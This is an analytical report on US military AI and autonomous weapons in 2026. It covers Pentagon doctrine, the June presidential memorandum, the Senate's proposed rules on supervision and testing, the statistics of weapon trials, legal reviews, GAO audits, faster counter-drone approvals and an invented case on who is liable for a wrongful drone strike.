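In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without announcing the change. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on the doctrine's new chapter on the future. The chapter describes current systems as "human in the loop", with a person starting each action, and forecasts a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

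A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This doesn't contradict the doctrine chapter, which describes a possible future, because the official was describing the present. A doctrine chapter doesn't approve any weapon, so an autonomous weapon would still need the senior reviews unless it was exempt or had a waiver.

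Officials have a serious argument about speed. If an enemy's weapons choose targets in two seconds and an American operator needs 20, the United States may lose its weapons before it can use them. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy has to consider the new capabilities that adversaries will bring to battle. CSIS goes further, arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement. But CSIS recommends gaining experience in US-controlled training and exercises, which is a much smaller step than sending autonomous weapons to war.

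The argument is most convincing for defence against missiles and drones, and the 2023 directive already exempts supervised weapons of that kind from senior review. It is less convincing for a vehicle that searches a corridor for an hour, where a pause of 20 seconds before each shot would often matter little. Jamming may be a better reason for autonomy in that case, because a robot that cannot reach its operator cannot get approval.

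The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm, which appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. According to NOTUS, the United States had listed a girls' school as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Requiring a person to approve that strike would not have prevented it if the person had relied on the same wrong entry.

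### The June memorandum

On 5 June, Trump signed the order to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the defence secretary to issue a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not specify whether the Pentagon should keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the senior reviews or the exemptions.

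Its general policy orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action when needed. If the new directive applied that definition strictly, it might rule out a weapon that nobody could contact after launch. But a drone like the Shrike is useful to armies mainly because it keeps going without a link to its operator, so the Pentagon is unlikely to read the definition that way.

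The memorandum also makes the Pentagon's position in the supplier dispute official policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year.

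EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights, while Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomes the updated policies and the plans to hire more technical experts. Both judgements were premature on autonomous weapons, because the memorandum leaves the important choices to whoever writes the new directive.

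Whether the Pentagon met the September deadline is unclear. If it did, the categories and reviews of 2023 may have changed.

Specialists had proposed quite different changes. Just Security proposed that the Pentagon keep the main definitions and explain the uncertain cases, such as the scattered tanks. CSIS proposed that the definition of an autonomous weapon include software that selects targets and directs other machines, even if the software is not installed in a weapon. This would suit portable systems well, because if one program can send orders to boats, drones and ground robots, a review of each machine may miss the software that chooses the targets. But CSIS also suggests covering any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is so broad that it could include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. Its narrower wording, limited to software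 that can select and engage targets without an operator, would be easier to apply.

### Can the Pentagon be its own safeguard?

Horowitz told NOTUS that possible changes to the directive were not a great worry, because the military will put reliability first in the weapons it uses. His confidence is reasonable because commanders don't want weapons that miss, break down or hit their own troops, and they suffer some of the consequences when this happens.

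However, the Patriot force had an interest in reliability and still shot down a Tornado. That interest is also weaker when the victims are foreign civilians, whom commanders may never hear about. A weapon can be reliable while leaving little to human judgment. One that hits 99 per cent of the pickup trucks in a district would be very reliable, but it would be a disaster if most of the drivers were farmers.

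Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the legal and ethical risks. Critics of relying on Pentagon policy can also point out that it changes easily. A deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 text, and one sentence in a presidential memorandum was enough to reopen it. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering and had received no answer when NOTUS interviewed him. Gallego fears that taking people out of the decision makes killing easier, and therefore going to war easier too.

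Flexibility also has advantages. Rounds expects new inventions to overtake any AI policy within about six months, and Congress usually needs longer than that to amend a law. A statute that named particular sensors or programs would soon be out of date. This objection is weaker against a statute that requires reviews, records and a human decision, because those requirements don't depend on the technology. Horowitz, the former official, also wants Congress to act. He told NOTUS that lawmakers could make a difference by passing a law that establishes "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force.

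### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished such a text on 10 June, as part of its annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that it largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology and tried to regulate how it does so.

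The bill would put the directive's review process and its phrase about human judgment into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and end an attack, and that fail-safe mechanisms let them take manual control. The directive has no such general rule, since it allows officials to approve autonomous weapons that no operator supervises. If the final law applied these requirements to every autonomous weapon, a drone like the V2U with no radio would be very hard to justify.

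Still, those requirements let an operator intervene without requiring the operator to approve anything, so the patrol robot with the ten-second veto would meet them. NOTUS fairly observes that the bill does not explain what appropriate human judgment would look like, although the bill lists what the machine must make possible. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The only decision the bill would reserve for people without exception is whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

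The bill would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. This would help investigators but would be difficult on a small attack drone, which destroys its computer when it explodes. The drone would have to transmit the record before impact, and it may have lost its link by then. Fully learned software may also contain no readable chain of reasoning to save. Engineers could at least record the camera picture, the software version and the operator's last command.

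The committee gave the Pentagon's operational test office the job of checking that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so it is doubtful that the office could carry out the required tests.

A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents to Congress. The repository could be especially useful for portable systems. If one company's software runs on a boat, a truck and a drone, a fault on the boat could also occur on the other two, whose crews may serve in different armed forces and otherwise never hear about it. Near misses matter because they are more common than accidents. The systems covered by the final law would determine whether the repository includes accidents like the capsizing off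 California, in which the drone boat was not attacking anything.

### The bill in December

The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but the full Senate never debated it. A motion to begin debate failed 50 to 46 in July, short of the 60 votes required. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise.

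On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a large package that may combine government funding with the defence bill. Thune said negotiations were continuing and the text might appear that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Some Democrats want the package to cut off money for the war against Iran, and that demand could delay it. Until the text is published, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it keeps the rules on supervision, testing and incident reports.

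Government funding runs out on 11 December, and the defence bills expire if Congress has not passed a final version by 3 January 2027. If they expire, Congress would have to start again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Reed, whose bill supplied most of the Senate provisions, is in line to chair the committee that would write the next version.

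## Testing and legal review when systems are fielded quickly

The 2023 directive requires testers to try autonomous weapons in realistic conditions but sets no number of trials. Statistically, testers need roughly 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Swarm Aero's live-fire test in Florida had three trials. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has sped up its reviews of counter-drone weapons and cut the office that oversees weapon tests.

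### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a drone attacks the wrong object with an unknown probability $p$ on each flight. The chance that it makes no mistake in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is high, a long clean record would be very lucky. Testers can therefore look for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

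If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit is therefore 3 per cent after 100 trials without a failure and 1 in 1,000 after 3,000. If one trial fails, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the 1 in 1,000 claim. The approximation is poor for very small numbers of trials. By the exact formula, three trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent.

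Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. At that rate, if all 50,000 of Ukraine's guided Shrikes attacked once, about 50 would fail. Showing that the rate is no worse than this takes 3,000 trials, or 150 days at 20 trials a day.

Testers have to decide in advance what counts as a trial. Having a drone attack a tank on an empty range 3,000 times provides good evidence that it can hit tanks, but testers can learn whether it will avoid attacking ambulances only by including ambulances in the trials.

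### When old results stop counting

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. A hundred flights past the same van on the same sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to a hundred. If testers run $n$ trials in groups of $m$, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 3,000 trials in groups of 100 and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the testers have the equivalent of about 275 independent trials. They can then claim a failure rate below 1.1 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent.

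A system can also fail more often in a new landscape than it did in testing. Suppose a recognition program fails once in 10,000 trials in open fields, but once in 50 near trees. Testers run 3,000 trials, only 30 of them near trees. They have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the army then sends the system to a sector where half of its targets are near trees, it will fail about once in 100 uses.

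Only some test results still apply when the software moves to a new host machine. If a truck carries the same camera at the same height as a buggy, recognition trials on the buggy are good evidence for the truck, but testers have to repeat the braking trials.

Retraining a model is harder to deal with, because engineers cannot tell what has changed by inspecting the new model. Training it on snowy pictures may make it worse in sand. Strictly, the count of clean trials restarts at zero after retraining. RACER's engineers can retrain their perception model in a day, but 3,000 new field trials at 20 a day would take five months. Engineers can rerun recorded scenes overnight to check that the model still handles them, but this does not show how it handles scenes they never recorded.

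Earlier trials cannot put a limit on the failure rate when an enemy adapts. An unusual object that confuses the software may turn up once in 10,000 trials on a test range, but an enemy who discovers the weakness can put one beside every tank. The failure rate then depends on how quickly the enemy learns and how quickly engineers respond.

### Five ways to look for faults

Simulation is the cheapest way to run many trials. A computer can run thousands of simulated missions overnight, including some too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a truck. Simulation works well for testing planning and control, because engineers can model a truck's brakes accurately. It is less reliable for testing learned perception, because the artificial images may leave out mud on the lens or glare from wet leaves. A million clean runs show only that failures are rare in the simulator. To estimate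 how far simulated results differ from real ones, engineers can film real scenes, rebuild them in the simulator and compare the program's results on both. If it misses 2 per cent of the simulated vehicles and 8 per cent of the real ones, they know not to trust the simulator's failure rate.

Field trials use the real sensors, radio link and operator. Testers can begin with an unarmed vehicle on an empty course, then add traffic, smoke and jamming, and finally soldiers who play the enemy. Faults then tend to appear before they can do much harm. But field trials are slow, and testers choose almost every object on the range. The trials measure how well the software recognises those objects, and may reveal little about how it handles others, such as an unfamiliar type of tractor.

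In adversarial testing, a separate team tries to make the system fail. An afternoon of deliberate attempts may expose a weakness that 3,000 ordinary trials would miss. However, the results can't be turned into a failure rate, because the team was looking for failures. If it finds none, the system may be robust, or the team may have had too little time or imagination.

Run-time assurance works during the mission. A complex program proposes each command, and a simple monitor predicts where the command would take the machine. If the machine would cross a safety limit, the monitor gives control to a basic routine, which might stop the vehicle or turn the aircraft back. The monitor must do this early enough for the routine to work. The loaded truck in the earlier braking example needs 25 metres to stop, so its monitor must switch control at least 25 metres before the edge of the truck's permitted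 area.

Because the monitor is simple, engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a learned program. It can enforce limits on position, speed and height as long as its measurements are right. But to enforce a rule such as "never fire at a civilian car", it would have to recognise civilian cars, which requires a perception program with the same weaknesses as the learned program. It can still limit the damage by keeping the gun locked outside a set area. Engineers also have to choose the right limit for the situation, as the towboat accident off California showed.

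Monitoring after fielding provides the most realistic evidence. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 31,000 missions in October 2026, and a fault that occurs once in 1,000 missions would have appeared about 31 times. To calculate the fault rate, an army has to record failed missions as well as successful ones. With learned perception, someone also has to check a sample of the camera images by hand, because the software leaves no record of people it fails to detect. But a small attack drone destroys much of the evidence when it explodes, and monitoring detects a fatal error only after someone has died.

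### The weapon review

Lawyers depend on these test results when they decide whether a state may use a weapon at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The campaign group Article 36 is named after this rule.

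Each state reviews its own weapons. Military lawyers usually lead the review, with help from engineers, testers and doctors. No international body checks their conclusions, and the state does not have to publish them. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires these reviews, but its own policy also requires them.

Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider how the armed forces expect to use it and leave the commander to judge whether each later attack is lawful, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could use one to commit murder.

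This division is less clear for autonomous weapons, because the software helps tell soldiers from civilians. The lawyers therefore need to know how often it gets this wrong, in what conditions and with which objects. If testers tried the weapon only in a desert, the lawyers can approve it only for deserts or send it back for more tests.

The treaty has no specific rule on software updates, so states have to decide when one makes a weapon "new". A sensible test is whether the update could change an answer the lawyers relied on. A retrained recognition program could do so, as could an update that adds a type of target, enlarges the search area or lets the weapon fire without approval, but a better battery display could not. A new host machine needs another review if it affects the weapon's aim, what its sensors can see or the operator's ability to stop an attack.

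Small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose the lawyers approved a program that mistook 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. If each monthly update adds 0.2 percentage points, no single update looks important, but after a year the error rate is 3.4 per cent. Engineers should therefore compare every version with the one the lawyers reviewed, not just with last month's. The lawyers could also save time by specifying in the first review which error rates would require another.

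### Ten military AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 after a two-year audit, examined whether the Pentagon follows its own "Responsible AI" policy. The policy is a set of six principles from 2021 that cover areas including oversight, testing and monitoring.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI project. Some projects recognise targets, while others process surveillance data or help officers with tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025 and that GAO updated its project summaries until March 2026.

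Officials had identified risks in using the system in operations in six cases but not in the other four, which could mean that those projects were harmless or that nobody had looked hard enough. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's output after fielding, and three did not know. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so.

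Some offices could not check what they had bought. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the GAO report, the Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models. A lawyer reviewing a weapon cannot judge whether the training pictures included the right landscape if the supplier keeps them secret.

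The central office responsible for the policy was also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration might have eased problems they had during that period.

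GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter, including a meeting schedule, and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both. But officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganising, and a GAO representative confirmed that the Pentagon had made neither change by 22 October, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

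The survey can't show how common these problems are. The Pentagon counted 378 AI projects in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had picked its ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers could reflect a department-wide share of anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The answers also came from officials describing their own work, and some projects were at an early stage, when a team may not yet have planned its monitoring. The staffing figures don't depend on a sample, because they describe the whole office.

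### A smaller test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently oversees the Pentagon's weapon tests. The armed services run most tests themselves, while the office sets policy, examines the plans of major programmes and reports to Congress on whether the weapons work.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office previously had 94 staff. Hegseth said a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Later accounts describe a cut of about three-quarters, probably because they start from the number of authorised posts, which included 126 for civilians alone.

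GAO examined the effects of the staff cuts in a June 2026 report. The number of programmes the office oversees had been between 237 and 266 for several years, but it fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. The cuts don't account for the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and new equipment, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

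The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, often outside their own fields, and lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That gap matters especially for small drones, because jamming is the main reason for giving them terminal guidance. GAO concluded that weapons with unknown faults were more likely to reach troops, but it did not identify any that had.

By August 2026 the office had removed its annual reports, including old ones, from public view, and readers needed a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said that adversaries could use AI to compile a profile of American weaknesses from the reports (Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026)). The concern is reasonable, since a list of conditions in which a tracker fails would help an enemy. But the office could leave out such details and still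 publish whether a weapon passed. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, argue that the public reports help get dangerous faults fixed.

### Code written by AI

The Pentagon's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026), which took effect on 8 September, also sets rules for AI-written code. It encourages programmers to use AI but treats the resulting code as "unverified input" that must pass the same kinds of review and security tests as code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-written change to functions critical to safety or security, and the developers remain accountable for the result.

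This rule would cover an AI-written change to the code that stops a robot at the edge of its permitted area, but it may miss other changes that affect safety. For example, an AI tool might make a tracker faster by storing fewer pictures of its target. The team might class this as a performance improvement, even though it makes the tracker more likely to switch from following a tank to following a van.

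Reviewers can also suffer from automation bias. The Pentagon's guidance site code.mil warns that generative AI introduces new kinds of error and turns developers from creators into reviewers. If a tool writes 5,000 lines in a day and a careful reviewer can check 200 lines an hour, reviewing one day's output takes 25 hours. A team under pressure may approve code it has only skimmed.

Reading the code does not reveal what a trained model has learned, either. The few hundred lines that run a recognition program may be free of errors even if the model relies on snow to identify wolves. For AI systems, the instruction therefore requires measurable performance benchmarks. Each system must meet them before deployment, and staff must monitor them continuously while it is in use. These requirements are firmer than the 2021 principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that those principles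 came in a memo, not a department instruction.

The instruction exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use. This lets engineers experiment freely, but a team that wants to send its prototype to troops may then have to check months of AI-written code at once. The instruction also adds work for the shrunken test office, whose testers should plan early, observe development and accept automated test results if these are realistic enough. Judging that requires people who know the subject.

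### Ten days for a legal review

Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of counter-drone systems, mainly for bases and other sites in the United States. The memorandum covers sensors and jammers as well as weapons. The directive on autonomous weapons already exempts many supervised anti-drone guns from its reviews by senior officials, so safety and legal reviews are among the main checks left on those guns, and the memorandum speeds up both.

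Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to the official announcement that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. An armed service may not repeat a system's safety review if its configuration and use are the same, unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must also draw on other organisations' approvals and test data when they make comparable decisions.

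ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, to deal with delay, the memorandum assigns a responsible official and a deadline to each obstacle to approval. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant temporary or conditional approval while the paperwork continues. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the person who made it must notify Hegseth's office.

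Some of these delays have little to do with safety. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that as of May 2025 the policy office and the armed services kept separate lists of the sites covered by a special counter-drone law, and that the lists disagreed. More interceptor testing would not resolve that disagreement. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will also keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. If one base discovers that an interceptor's debris falls farther than expected, another base can learn of it without repeating the mistake.

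Ten days may be enough to review a familiar interceptor with complete test data. The ten days begin only when the lawyers have the information they need, so under the memorandum they don't have to guess. But they may face pressure to treat sparse data as complete. Thirty trials without a failure, for example, rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. That level of assurance might be acceptable for a detector that alerts a guard, but not for an automatic gun near an airport.

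Reusing a review is safe only if the two uses are alike. An anti-drone gun beside a city may be mechanically identical to one that passed its tests at a remote desert base, but it has homes behind its targets and more harmless objects in the sky around it. If officials count this as the same use, they will miss the main risk. A retrained recognition program should also count as a material change, even if nobody has touched the gun.

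In February 2026, border officers near El Paso, Texas, used a laser on loan from the Pentagon to shoot down what they believed were drug cartel drones, but the objects were metallic party balloons. According to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, nobody had coordinated the operation with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then closed the airspace within 11 miles (18 kilometres) of the city's airport. People, not an autonomous system, misidentified the balloons. The laser evidently worked, so a test that counted only hits would have rated the operation a success.

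Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Officials now have to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of through a deputy general counsel. The new version also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with that deputy. These changes give the task force, which is responsible for speed, a larger part in the legal process, but they do not show that the Pentagon has abolished fielding reviews.

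Officials face more pressure to approve a request than to refuse it, because a refusal creates a signed record that can reach senior leaders within weeks, while a bad approval may cause no trouble for years. The Pentagon could correct this by having officials who approve a system sign a statement listing the tests they relied on and the failure rate those tests can rule out.

### What a delay costs

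The U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations* reports that Ross, who directs the task force, prefers to think about "the risk of inaction". If an attack drone kills soldiers while a working interceptor has not yet been approved, the delay has contributed to their deaths. A Ukrainian unit that refused to use an evacuation robot until it had completed 3,000 clean trials would leave wounded people at the front for months.

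A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a system would be useful for $M$ months from today. It prevents $b$ deaths a month, and its faults cause $h$. A test programme of $m$ months would reduce deaths from faults to $h'$ a month. Waiting for the tests saves more lives if

$$(h-h')(M-m) > (b-h)\,m$$

A hypothetical system prevents ten deaths a month, causes two, and has a useful life of 24 months. If testing would reduce the deaths it causes to 0.5 a month, a three-month delay for testing would be worthwhile, because it would prevent 31.5 deaths after fielding and lead to 24 during the delay. A six-month delay would prevent 27 and lead to 48, so testing for that long would result in more deaths than it prevented.

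But nobody knows $h$ before the tests, and officials who want the system will tend to assume it is small. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, though the system may protect soldiers while its faults kill civilians who never agreed to the risk. A state can't justify an unlawful weapon on the grounds that the weapon saves soldiers.

Hegseth has said that the Pentagon means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This makes sense if the acquisition risk is wasted money. The Pentagon can buy five kinds of interceptor, find that three are useless and still have two good ones sooner than it otherwise would. But an undiscovered fault in a weapon puts the troops who receive it at risk in operations. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth went further and said that for military AI the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Whether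 that is true depends on the machine, because a gun that mistakes a light aircraft for a drone can kill everyone aboard, while a supply robot that gets stuck only loses its cargo.

Faster fielding does not always require fewer tests. GAO compared Pentagon policy with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and use digital twins, which are computer models linked to a real product. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, GAO found that the Pentagon's rules for its main weapon programmes largely omitted these practices. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part.

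An army can also field a system with its most dangerous function switched off. For example, it could install the anti-drone gun at twenty bases at once, require a soldier to approve every shot, and record what the software would have fired at by itself. If each base saw five flying objects a day, the army would have records of 3,000 real encounters in a month, with a person available to catch mistakes. The gun would give soldiers some protection immediately, while the lawyers got evidence from the places where it would be used. They would still learn little about how the software would perform once an enemy began to study the gun.

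## Who answers for a wrongful strike

Attack drones that have passed their tests and legal reviews will still sometimes kill the wrong people. The following invented case shows how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible when nobody meant to harm civilians.

An army is at war with a neighbouring state. Both countries have joined Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States bought and donated the army's attack drones. One American company, the developer, wrote the software for the drones' commercial guidance module. Another, the integrator, fitted the module to the drones. A week before the strike, the developer sent out an update that made the tracker faster but also more likely to switch to a similar object. Nobody had noticed the second effect. A colonel had approved the drones for use against military traffic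 on a certain road.

An operator marks a military truck on that road. The radio link drops, and the truck passes behind a barn just as a civilian van comes out from the other side. The tracker follows the van, and the drone hits it and kills the two people inside.

### The operator

Under the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects is a war crime. A prosecutor would have to prove both intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The operator meant to destroy a truck and did not know that the drone would hit a van, so on these facts the operator is not guilty.

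The operator's failure to stop the drone would not support a conviction either. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) discusses a similar case in which a weapon set to attack a tank hits a bus full of civilians. Bo notes that people are responsible for failing to act only if they could have acted, and the drone's operator had lost the link.

The operator might still have been careless. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An operator who marked a blurred shape without asking a second drone's crew what it was could break that rule even if the shape turned out to be a truck. But neither treaty makes a failure to take precautions a war crime in itself, so the army would have to deal with it under its own disciplinary rules.

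### The commander

A prosecutor could try to charge the colonel with directing the attack, because the colonel approved the drones' use. That charge would need the same proof of intent and knowledge and would fail for the same reason.

Commanders can also be guilty of failing to control their forces. The prosecutor would have to prove that forces under the colonel's effective control committed a crime, and that the colonel knew or should have known about it but failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or report it to the authorities. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, because it covers a commander who never asked obvious questions. But this charge requires a crime by a subordinate, and the operator did not commit one.

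SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes one attempt to solve this problem by treating the weapon itself as the subordinate. The main objection is that a crime requires a guilty mind, which a drone does not have. The colonel would also need effective control over the drone. Some lawyers take this to mean constant monitoring and the ability to abort the mission, both of which ended when the link dropped.

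National law may be stricter. SIPRI reports that some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat negligence as a disciplinary matter. A national prosecutor would have to show what a careful colonel would have done, such as asking what the update had changed. Some lawyers argue that a commander who knows an available update would make a weapon more accurate is negligent if they do not install it. In this case, prompt installation caused the problem, so a duty to install updates makes sense only alongside a duty to test them.

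### The reviewers

The lawyers and testers approved the software before the update. To blame them for the deaths, an investigator would have to show that the update changed something their approval relied on, that they knew or should have known about the change, and that another review would probably have found the fault. Carelessness would not make the reviewers war criminals, because people who assist a crime are guilty under the Rome Statute only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. They would be more likely to lose their posts.

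Their state could still be responsible, because a country that has joined Additional Protocol I breaches it by failing to review a new weapon properly. A thorough review can also provide evidence against other people. If the lawyers had approved the drone only for roads without civilian traffic, and the unit's manual included that limit, the manual would help a prosecutor prove what the colonel knew when the drone was used on a busy road.

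### The two companies

The purpose requirement would also protect the companies' engineers at the ICC, since they built the system to hit military targets. The victims' families would have a better chance suing for compensation. In an ordinary product liability case, they would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the deaths.

Engineers could look for the cause by running video of similar scenes through the old and new versions of the software. If only the new version switches to the van, the update is probably at fault. If both versions follow the truck when using the camera the developer recommended but lose it when using a cheaper one the integrator installed, the integrator is probably at fault. Each company has a reason to blame the other, so the families might have to sue both.

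The developer's argument that nobody could have predicted a switch to this particular van would be weak, because engineers already know that trackers can switch targets. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), it is enough that the kind of harm is foreseeable, even if the exact way it happens is not.

In an American court, the companies could also raise the government contractor defence. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. The pilot's father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers involved.

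The developer would probably fail this test. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the US Supreme Court repeated that the defence generally does not cover stock products, or defects that the government's specifications did not address. The developer sells the module commercially, and the government never asked for an update that made the tracker less reliable. The integrator's position would be stronger if the government had specified the cheaper camera and the integrator had warned that it could make the tracker lose its target.

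In *Hencely*, a soldier sued Fluor, a service contractor, for negligent supervision after one of its employees, a Taliban operative, set off a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016. The blast permanently disabled the soldier. The court ruled six to three that federal law did not block the claim, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* concludes that claimants can now proceed by showing that what the company did differed from what the government wanted.

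The families would still face practical problems, because a court would have to decide which country's law applied and much of the evidence might be secret. According to the law firm Freshfields, the dissenting judges warned that such cases could require classified material and the questioning of military commanders.

### The state

The state can be responsible for its army's strike even if no individual is guilty. SIPRI explains that a claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and broke one of its obligations. Attribution is easy here, because the operator and the colonel are soldiers. It is less clear whether the strike broke an obligation.

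Additional Protocol I prohibits making civilians "the object of attack", which some lawyers read as banning only deliberate attacks. The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction of an autonomous weapon does not in itself violate the law of war. Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm that their autonomous weapons cause, including through malfunctions. The invented drone follows a target that a person chose, but the same disagreement would apply to unintended harm caused by its tracker.

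On the Swiss view, the state could owe full reparation. On the American view, it would owe nothing for the malfunction itself, though it could offer a voluntary payment and might still be responsible for failing to review the update. The Swiss view has the advantage of placing the cost on the party that chose the weapon and could have demanded better tests. But a state might then have to pay for a fault that no reasonable test would have found.

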